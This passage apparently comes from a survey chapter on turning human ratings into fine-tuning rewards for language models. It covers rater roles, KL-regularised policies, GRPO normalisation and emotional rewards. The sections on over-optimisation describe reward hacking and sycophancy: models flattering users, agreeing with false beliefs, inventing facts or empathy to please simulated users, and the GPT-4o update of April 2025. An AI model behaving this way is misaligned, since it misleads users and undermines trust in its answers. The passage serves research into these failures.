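Coyne argues that how a developer should combine ratings depends on why the developer is asking people for them, which most projects leave unclear. He distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters in the *extension* role apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Those in the *evidence* role help the designers find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks. Those in the *authority* role have a right to help decide how the system behaves. Each role implies a different response to a rater who disagrees with the rest.

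| Role | Response to a dissenting reader |
|---|---|
| Extension | Overrule the reader if the designers disagree, and stop using readers who often differ from them |
| Evidence about a fact | Treat the reader as probably mistaken, unless they know more than the others |
| Evidence about a community | Keep the answer, because it shows that some people think this way |
| Authority | Count the reader's vote, and don't exclude them for disagreeing |

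Coyne finds all three in practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Coyne puts Ziegler and colleagues' work in the same category because they gave raters instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne interprets as gathering evidence.

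Under extension, a publisher who wants frank elegies could side with reader 1 about the elegy against the majority, while a publisher who prefers cheerful notes would treat reader 1's answers as errors. The factual version of evidence fits badly, because readers 2 and 3 can report only that they weren't moved, which doesn't show that reader 1 wasn't. The three scores are better evidence about a community in which some people find P very moving and others don't. For this kind of evidence, Coyne recommends keeping the proportions of different answers instead of reducing them to a majority verdict.

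But a publisher that knows the proportions still has to decide which text to print. It can decide according to its own aims, or give readers the authority to decide. Coyne says that if readers have this authority, further moral argument is needed to settle how to combine their votes, though majority rule is a natural starting point. He also thinks raters have authority only if they represent the wider population and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. Asking a few hired raters for their opinions isn't enough to meet these conditions.

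Coyne recommends choosing the readers' role separately for each question. Style can follow the designers' preferences, partly because the product is theirs. Offensiveness depends on what the community thinks, and politically contested behaviour calls for giving readers authority over the decision. For a condolence letter, the sender could choose the tone while a sample of bereaved people shows which phrases hurt. The developer would still have to decide how much each part counts towards the reward, and Coyne acknowledges that his proposal doesn't settle this.

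Coyne warns against combining conflicting roles. A developer who claims to represent the public but removes raters for disagreeing with the designers is still applying the designers' judgement. Coyne worries that such claims can make the raters appear responsible for harm. Treating dissent as noise can also lead to *majoritarian collapse*, his term for ignoring a minority's preferences when they matter ethically.

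### The case for averaging

One argument for the mean is that random errors cancel out. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that a typical answer in their well-being survey was off by about 16 points. With errors of that size, the average of five independent answers is typically off by about 7 points, and the average of 100 by 1.6. The mean also suits a developer who has to give everyone the same text. If every reader is equally likely to receive it, the text with the highest average has the best expected reaction.

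Differences in taste don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose half of a hospital's patients want a plain letter about their diagnosis and half want a warm one. A third letter falls between the two.

| | Plain letter | Warm letter | In-between letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | 90 | 10 | 55 |
| The other half | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 55 |

The in-between letter has the highest mean, although nobody likes it best. Asking more patients would only make the hospital more certain of these averages. Using the median or maximin instead of the mean would select the same letter. If each patient got the letter they preferred, the average would be 90.

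In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a similar example with two equally common types of user. Any single policy achieves half the average utility of giving each type its preferred response. Their training method adapts a policy to groups of users, which may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone.

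This approach requires a developer to know which groups a user belongs to before choosing a response, and membership in those groups has to help predict what the user likes. A hospital may know a patient's age and diagnosis without knowing whether the patient would prefer the plain letter or the warm one.

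## What fine-tuning does with the reward

After a developer combines readers' reactions into one reward per text, training makes the policy write high-reward texts more often. The size of the increase depends on how much the rewards differ, the penalty β, and how likely the starting model was to write each text.

### The best policy for a given reward

The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, we can work out exactly which policy gets the highest value:

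1. Written out in full, the objective is the sum over all texts y of π(y) · [r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y))], where π is the policy and ρ is the starting model.
2. The reward r(y) equals β · ln(e^(r(y)/β)). The objective is therefore −β times the sum of π(y) · ln(π(y) / [ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β)]).
3. Multiplying each text's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) gives it a weight. Dividing these weights by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π*.
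4. In terms of π*, the objective is β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
5. The policy has no effect on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

The result is

π*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) gives the same formula and explains that some methods use it to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Actual training only approximates the formula. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), common algorithms come close if they run long enough on a sufficiently flexible model.

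In the running example, the average scores divided by 100 are 0.637 for P (the elegy), 0.523 for R (the notice) and 0.410 for Q (the cheerful note). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each one. With β at 0.1, the factors e^(r/β) are about 582, 187 and 60. Dividing each factor by their total of 830 gives the policy's probabilities.

| | P | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
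| β = 1 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| β = 0.1 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| β = 0.01 | over 99.99% | about 0.001% | almost 0% |

Adding a constant to every reward changes none of these figures. It multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the total. The constant can differ between prompts, because the policy chooses only the reply. For example, adding 0.3 to the reward for every reply to a prompt that asks for a condolence letter, and nothing for prompts that ask for a notice, doesn't change the policy. A generous rater's offset cancels only if it raises the rewards of all the replies to a prompt equally.

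Scaling the rewards does change the result. Multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so the effect of a β of 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards. On the original scale of 0 to 100, a developer would need a β of 10 to get the 70%, 23% and 7% above.

Normalisation can affect how strongly training favours a text as well as which text it favours. The average z-scores for the same three texts are +0.41 for Q, 0 for R and −0.41 for P. Q ranks first, and the gaps are 3.6 times as large as those between the scaled averages. With β still at 0.1, the policy would write Q 98% of the time.

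If the rewards come from the Bradley–Terry model, β is 1, and the two texts start with equal probabilities, the policy's odds of writing one text instead of the other equal the predicted odds that a reader prefers it. In the running example, those odds are 72 to 28 for Q against P. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the policy's odds to more than 10,000 to 1, even though one of the three readers prefers P.

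The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose it writes P only 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between Q and R. With the average scores and a β of 0.1, P rises to 4.5%, while R gets 72%. A rare text needs a much higher reward to become common, and a text that the starting model could never write stays at 0%.

### Rescaling during training

Developers often *centre* a reward model by shifting its outputs so that they average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another method adds a small penalty, proportional to [r(chosen) + r(rejected)]², to the Bradley–Terry loss. This discourages the two rewards from drifting up or down together.

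Centring the rewards doesn't change the best policy, but it matters when developers mix predicted rewards with fixed ones. Suppose a reply that breaks a formatting rule gets a fixed reward of 0. If predicted rewards range from 0 to 1, that is the lowest possible reward. But the best Bradley–Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* produced rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and on that scale 0 would be higher than the rewards of many properly formatted replies.

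Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used, has the policy write replies and compares each reply's reward with the reward predicted for it. The difference is called the *advantage*. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one step.

Many versions of PPO also divide the rewards or advantages by their spread across a batch of prompts, because numbers that are too large can make training unstable. If the developer has already subtracted the KL penalty, the division shrinks the penalty and the reward together and mainly affects the size of each step. If the developer divides the rewards first and keeps the same β, dividing by 5 has the same effect as making β five times as large. In both cases, the divisor is the same for every prompt in the batch,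 so a large emotional difference still counts for more than a small one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't preserve this. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of replies. Each reply's advantage is its z-score within the group, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four condolence letters and four delivery notices, and readers score how much each one affects them.

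| | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Condolence letters | 20, 40, 60, 80 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Delivery notices | 50, 51, 52, 53 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

Rewards differ 20 times as much among the letters as among the notices, but training pushes equally hard on both groups. If the training objective also includes a KL penalty, dividing by each group's spread in effect makes β one-twentieth as large for the notices as for the letters. This is the narrow normalisation that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued against, applied separately to every prompt. Like z-scores for individual raters, it also amplifies noise. Some later variants of GRPO subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its spread, which preserves the difference in scale between the letters and the notices.

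### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a chatbot to improve a user's mood, with a language model playing the user. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every chatbot reply, the model playing the user reasons about how the user would feel, updates a mood score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's next message. The conversation ends when the user's goal is met, the mood score falls to zero or ten turns have passed. The reward for the whole conversation is the final mood score divided by 100.

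The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 scenarios about problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. In some runs, the model had to write out its reasoning before each reply. A reply that didn't follow the required format got a reward of zero, the lowest possible score. The test also used simulated users, in conversations about emotional support and in everyday chat.

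| | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO without written reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO with written reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 82.4 on the emotional-support test, which was the highest at the time. It improved much less in everyday chat, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. Its scores for mathematics and following instructions fell by less than two points.

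The language model DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 shows that the chatbot learned to raise the mood scores DeepSeek-V3 gives in that role. A higher score may also mean a better conversation for a person, but the experiment doesn't test that. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulated user derives each change in mood through explicit reasoning steps. Researchers can inspect those steps, but they can't check the score against anyone's actual mood. Wang and colleagues also mention that such scores correlate with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in single replies. This is some evidence that the scores reflect how empathetic a text is, but not that a distressed person would feel better after reading it.

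The scores also depend on how the researchers set up the simulated user. They made a more demanding version that is more reserved about its feelings and accepts 33% of the chatbot's approaches instead of 52%. With this user, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, although its training was the same. Models trained with the demanding user did worse than the other models even when the demanding user was the judge.

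Without written reasoning, models tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". These runs still scored above 60, so the simulated user must have given generic replies a fair amount of credit. Wang and colleagues argue that the versions with written reasoning learned real empathy instead of exploiting the reward. Their main evidence is that scores didn't rise just because replies got longer, which rules out only one kind of exploitation.

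They also used DeepSeek-V3 to classify the chatbot's replies, and found that praise and "deep empathy" became much more common while advice stayed rare. But their "deep empathy" category includes agreeing with the user's view through self-disclosure and telling a story about one's own life. A chatbot has no such life, so some of what they counted as empathy may have been invention or flattery. The model's goal in the prompt was to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them, and the prompt didn't mention being truthful.

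### Rewarding emotion in a booking assistant

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, also used a simulated user's emotions as a reward, but then tested the result with people. Their system, LUSTER, helps users with tasks such as finding and booking a suitable place. At each turn, it writes several replies. A simulated user reacts to each one with an emotion, which counts as +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The researchers then convert these values to z-scores, as in GRPO, and call the result the *emotion advantage*.

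| Reactions to four alternative replies | Emotion advantages |
|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| +1, +1, +1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, −1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | None, because the researchers drop groups with no variation |

A reply that leaves the user neutral in the second row gets the same punishment as one that upsets the user in the third row. The method also can't distinguish a dissatisfied user from an abusive one, since both count as −1. If all the replies upset the user equally, the system learns nothing from them.

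The team trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. *Sentiment* is the simulated user's average reaction on the same scale from −1 to +1. The error rate measures how often replies made up facts or left out ones they should have included.

| | Tasks completed | Sentiment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion in training | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Learns to label emotions | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
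| Labels, plus reward for sentiment | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels, plus reward for completing tasks | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels, plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Rewarding sentiment alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system learned to draw positive reactions even when its information was incomplete or invented. With a different base model, Phi-3.5-mini, the sentiment reward increased completed tasks from 47.5% to 49.8%, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But the error rate rose with this model too, from 1.38% to 1.79%.

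In the human test, paid workers used one of three systems to complete a task, then reported whether they had received all the information and how they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.22 for the version with both rewards, 4.05 for the one without emotion in training, and 3.86 for an older emotional system. Each average comes from fewer than 100 ratings, and the paper reports a statistically significant improvement only over the older system. The two versions of LUSTER also differ in several ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of the emotion reward. The test also left out the version trained on sentiment alone, so we don't know whether people would have liked it as much as the simulated users did.

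In the logs, the version with both rewards asked questions to clarify what people wanted in 73% of cases, compared with 53%. It also ended conversations warmly in 22% of cases, up from 10%. The added questions probably helped people get what they needed. The warm endings resemble the affectionate goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned when its developers rewarded hearts.

### How a higher reward can make replies worse

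*Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise the measured reward after the thing it stands for has stopped improving. For emotional rewards, the best-known result is *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Shapira and colleagues study one form, agreement with a user's false belief, and use the formula for the best policy to calculate when training makes it more common.

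Their result compares two groups of replies, those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β), taken over the replies that the starting model would write in each group, is higher for the agreeing group. When β is large, training changes the model little, and this amounts to comparing the groups' average rewards. When β is small, a few replies with very high rewards can dominate their group's average, even if the rest of the group scores badly.

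Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees half the time. Every correction gets a reward of 0.6. Nine tenths of the agreeing replies are dull and get 0.4, while the other tenth are charming and get 1.0. Agreeing replies average 0.46, so the reward seems to favour corrections.

| | Replies that agree with the false belief | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.53 |
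| β = 1 | 47% | 0.55 |
| β = 0.3 | 46% | 0.63 |
| β = 0.1 | 85% | 0.93 |

The average reward rises in every row. Agreement falls slightly at first, then rises sharply once training is strong enough to favour the charming replies over all others. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after weak training could easily conclude that the reward was safe.

The same thing can happen without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N replies to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. In the example, agreement falls from 50% to 23% with N = 4, but rises to 56% with N = 16 and 96% with N = 64.

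The effect is smaller if the starting model rarely agrees with the false belief. With β at 0.1, a model that agrees 1% of the time before training agrees about 5% of the time afterwards. Shapira and colleagues note that training makes little difference when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up.

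Optimisation amplifies bias that is already in the reward. In ordinary RLHF, that bias can come from raters. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants, and a tendency in human preference data to favour replies that match the user's views over accurate ones. The 2026 paper proposes, without direct evidence, that this may happen because a single reward mixes up displeasure at reading something wrong with displeasure at being contradicted. A reward for evoked emotion would have this problem by design, because the discomfort of being contradicted is part of what it measures.

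### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

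OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

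OpenAI gives no weights for these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how a useful extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from user feedback, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.7. The starting model is equally likely to write either, and β is 0.05. With the main signal alone, the honest reply leads by 0.2, and the policy writes it 98% of the time. If the reward is the average of the two signals, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and the policy writes the honest one 27% of the time.

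The tests before the release mostly missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Those results may have accurately reflected how people felt when they read the replies. But users' approval was part of what training had increased, so it was poor evidence that the model was good for them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

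OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs-up data caused the change. Several things changed at once, and the company published no experiment that removed them one by one.

### Training models to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a controlled experiment on tone rather than rewards. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

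The researchers used an automatic score and ratings from people to confirm that the models had become warmer. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the score uses GPT-2 to estimate how much more likely a text is to follow words such as "The friend said" than "The stranger said". It therefore measures the kind of relationship the text suggests, not how a reader feels.

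The researchers tested the original and warm models on questions with definite answers. They used 500 questions from each of three sets and 125 from the fourth, a test of whether models promote conspiracy theories.

| Type of question | Average rise in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
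| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and tasks. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four types of question, so it probably refers to particular models and conditions.

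In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), someone asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response". A frightened reader might find that answer kinder, so a reward for comfort alone could favour it.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one of the tests. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter on average, but allowing for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models' errors changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in general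 probably did not cause the warm models' errors. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

The training data may still have taught the models to be less accurate. The team told GPT-4o to keep the facts the same when it rewrote the replies, but checked only 50 of them. Telling models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also produced more errors in some cases, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

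The models in this experiment simply imitated examples and had no reward, so the result isn't a case of over-optimising one. It does show that training for one pleasant quality can unintentionally change another. If warm replies tend to be less accurate, a reward that raises warmth could also reduce accuracy, even if raters never knowingly prefer a false answer. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will have this effect, and they tested factual questions, not therapy or condolence.

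There is similar evidence for ordinary preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on 17 language models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant. It also cites 2024 work that found more sycophancy in larger models, so the effect of size remains unclear.

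Sycophantic AI also decreases people's prosocial intentions and promotes dependence, according to the title of a 2026 *Science* article by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). Dependence is a particular problem for developers who treat frequent use as a sign of satisfaction, because dependent users would raise that measure.

### Counter-rewards, later ratings and better questions

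Developers can still take readers' feelings into account by combining an emotional reward with others that limit it, asking for feedback later, or asking about more than whether a reply felt good.

The best evidence is for *counter-rewards*, which make pleasing users in the wrong way less rewarding. In LUSTER, adding a reward for completed tasks to the sentiment reward raised completion by nine percentage points, and sentiment stayed higher than without any emotional training. With Phi-3.5-mini, the version with both rewards also completed the most tasks, but its sentiment was lower than with either reward alone. The right balance therefore seems to depend on the model, and the GPT-4o update shows that adding new signals can upset it.

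Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user. They calculate the smallest change to the reward that keeps the model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before fine-tuning. In the made-up example with charming replies, the penalty would be about 0.17 when β is 0.1. When β is 1, no penalty would be needed, because training already reduces agreement slightly.

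The penalty only stops training from making the model agree more, so a model that starts out agreeing half the time would continue to do so. It also requires a way to recognise agreement and to tell when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a correct belief is usually fine. This is feasible for medical facts but much harder for statements that may be a kindness, a lie or both, such as a condolence letter's claim that the dead man was proud of his son.

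Delayed ratings could help when a reader's first reaction differs from their considered view, as with the patient who resents a letter at first and later appreciates it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it reported no results in either of its accounts. Later ratings would also be harder to use, because fewer people would answer, those who had stopped using the chatbot might not answer at all, and a person's view after a month could depend on dozens of other conversations. Waiting doesn't necessarily correct flattery either, because someone who never learns that a reply was wrong has no reason to lower its score.

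Better questions can at least reveal a problem that doesn't show up in a single score. Feng and colleagues measured task completion and errors separately from sentiment, and so discovered that their happiest simulated users were getting worse service. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releasing models, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block its release even when users rate it well.

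Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They say it is still unclear whether this would preserve both qualities. For the medical letter, appraisal questions could show whether a version comforted patients by leaving them confused.

Over-optimisation can also occur when the people who use a model have different preferences from those who supplied its training data. Sahu and Wells address this by training the model to do well even under the worst plausible change in preferences. They report better results than earlier methods on three sets of tests, including one about emotion. This could protect readers whose tastes were rare among the raters, but it wouldn't prevent flattery if nearly everyone enjoys being flattered.

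## What a single reward can and cannot represent

Training reduces each text to one number, which can be enough to represent one person's choices but leaves out much of how a group reacts and why. This causes problems that would remain even if every reader answered accurately. Careless ratings and excessive optimisation cause other problems.

### When one number is enough

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number per outcome can represent a person's preferences if, and only if, those preferences meet four conditions. The preferences are over gambles, in which chance decides the outcome. This suits language models, because a policy is a gamble over the texts it might write. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the conditions, which are roughly:

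- *Completeness:* given any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence:* a person who prefers A to B still does so when an equal chance of C replaces part of each.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

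A person who meets all four conditions always chooses the gamble with the highest expected *utility*, where utility is the number attached to each outcome. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so utility is measured on an interval scale.

We can find these numbers by offering gambles. In the running example, reader 1 likes P (the elegy) best, then R (the notice), then Q (the cheerful note). We set P's utility at 1 and Q's at 0, then offer reader 1 a choice between R for certain and a gamble that gives P with probability p and Q otherwise. R's utility is the value of p at which reader 1 is indifferent between the two.

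If that value is 0.5, reader 1's ratings of 90, 50 and 10 have the right spacing. But suppose reader 1 hates Q, the cheerful note, so much that the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of P, the elegy, is at least 80%. R's utility is then 0.8. A policy that writes P 70% of the time and Q 30% of the time has an average rating of 66, which is higher than R's 50, yet reader 1 would rather have R. Because training maximises an average, rewards should be spaced like utilities, but ordinary rating questions don't involve the gambles that would reveal that spacing.

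### Testing the conditions on feelings

Completeness is the most doubtful condition for emotional reactions. Suppose a bereaved reader receives two letters, one that consoles her and one that challenges her to think about a quarrel she never settled with the dead man. She may be unable to say which is better. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this inability from indifference, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared.

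Slightly improving one of the letters helps to show whether the reader is indifferent between them or unable to compare them. If she is indifferent, a better closing line in the consoling letter should be enough to make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, no pair of numbers fits, because the two original letters would need equal utilities and the improved one would then have to score higher than the challenging one. Forcing her to pick a winner would hide that she can't compare them.

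In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. A preferred option still gets a higher number, but one option can also get a higher number than another when the person can't compare them.

Transitivity can fail when readers can't notice small changes. Someone may see no difference between a letter with ten sentences of sympathy and one with eleven, or between eleven and twelve, and so on up to forty. Transitivity would then make ten and forty equally good, but most people would find forty excessive. A developer can treat this as a limit of perception and still assign numbers that decline gradually.

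Independence is harder to defend, because feelings depend on what else might have happened. A patient who knows that the news is bad may prefer a blunt letter to a gentle one. If the same patient has a 90% chance of an all-clear, they may prefer the gentle letter for the other 10% of cases, because the bad news would follow hope. The chance of an all-clear is the same whichever letter they choose, so under independence it shouldn't affect the choice. We can still satisfy independence by counting "bad news after hoping" as a separate outcome, but the utility then depends on both the text and the reader's expectations.

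The continuity axiom rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is acceptable. A publisher might claim that it would never risk sending a joke to a grieving parent, however small the chance and however much other readers gained. If it means this literally, no finite number can represent how bad that outcome is. In practice, anyone who sends thousands of letters accepts some risk of a mix-up.

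These conditions concern one person's preferences, but in 1955 John Harsanyi extended the result to groups. Suppose each member's preferences meet the conditions, the group's preferences also meet them, and the group respects unanimous preferences. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the problem of comparing two readers' feelings remains.

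### The dispute over scalar reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should have several explicit rewards, partly because maximising a single number risks unsafe or unethical behaviour.

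Bowling and colleagues worked out what must be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. If the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are sufficient. If it can depend only on the latest step, the goal must also meet a fifth condition. This condition is that putting the same step before two possible continuations may weaken the preference between them by a fixed factor, but can't reverse it.

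Stories often break this fifth condition. A reader may prefer a quiet ending after a hectic opening but a dramatic ending after a slow one. Adding separate rewards for the opening and the ending cannot represent both preferences, but a single reward for the whole story can. Ziegler and colleagues scored their continuations this way.

Another objection concerns goals with a limit. To adapt an abstract example from Bowling and colleagues, suppose a publisher wants its texts to be as moving as possible, provided that average distress doesn't exceed 20.

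| | How moving | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| Frank elegies | 80 | 30 |
| Gentle elegies | 50 | 10 |
| Half frank elegies, half notices | 45 | 15 |
| Half gentle elegies, half notices | 30 | 5 |

The publisher prefers gentle elegies to frank ones because the frank ones exceed the limit. When notices make up half the output, both kinds are within the limit, and the publisher prefers the frank ones. This reversal violates independence. If each text has a fixed reward, the same kind of elegy must have the higher reward in both cases.

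*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals in which any two outcomes can be compared and all values share a common measure. Whether that is a defect depends on the goal. A developer who has decided how to weigh comfort against honesty can express that decision in one number. Vamplew and colleagues' worry applies more to a developer who hasn't decided, because training will set a trade-off anyway.

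### Spread, readers and reasons

A text that two readers both score at 50 has the same mean as a text that one scores at 0 and the other at 100. The first is mediocre to both readers, while the second is wonderful to one and worthless to the other. A developer could subtract a penalty for disagreement, such as half the standard deviation. The second text then gets a reward of 25, but so does a text that both readers score at 25, and another formula would only change which reactions get the same reward.

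A reward can also fail to reflect who is reading. A literature student may admire a frank elegy that is unbearable for someone whose father died last week. If the prompt doesn't identify the reader, the reward model has to give the elegy the same reward for both.

A single reward also omits the reasons for a reaction. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of two comments, one calling a reply redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both could become a reward of 0.8. Similarly, one condolence letter might score 40 because it is cold, and another because it gets the dead man's name wrong. Changing one word would fix the second letter, but the score doesn't show that.

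*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much of literary taste a single score can capture. The researchers collected stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. To make the votes more meaningful, they required at least 10 upvotes per story and a clear gap in votes between the two. The winner also had to have been posted later, so that it hadn't simply had more time to collect votes. They balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had won 65% of the time.

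The best reward model, trained on 43,827 pairs of stories, picked the more popular story in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model tested. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote new stories for 40 prompts, and the reward model chose the best and worst for each. When 46 people compared these, they agreed with the reward model only 56.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These pairs had the largest predicted gaps, so the result is weak support for using the score to train a model to write stories.

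A simpler model, built to show which features predicted success, gave positive weight to warm depictions of close families and negative weight to vivid depictions of pain, illness or death. It was right for only 61% of pairs, so these weights are a rough guide to the forum's taste. Still, a reward with the same tendency would lower the score of a frank elegy even for readers who wanted one. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that pooling votes reduces creative quality to a single axis.

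### Variety across texts

A reader who asks for ten poems usually wants ten different ones, but a reward that scores each poem separately doesn't measure how much they vary. Suppose a model can write two poems, with rewards of 0.80 and 0.75, and starts out equally likely to write either. With the KL penalty's weight β at 0.01, the best policy writes the first poem 99.3% of the time, so there is about a 93% chance that all ten requests produce that poem. A larger β preserves some of the starting model's variety, regardless of whether readers value it.

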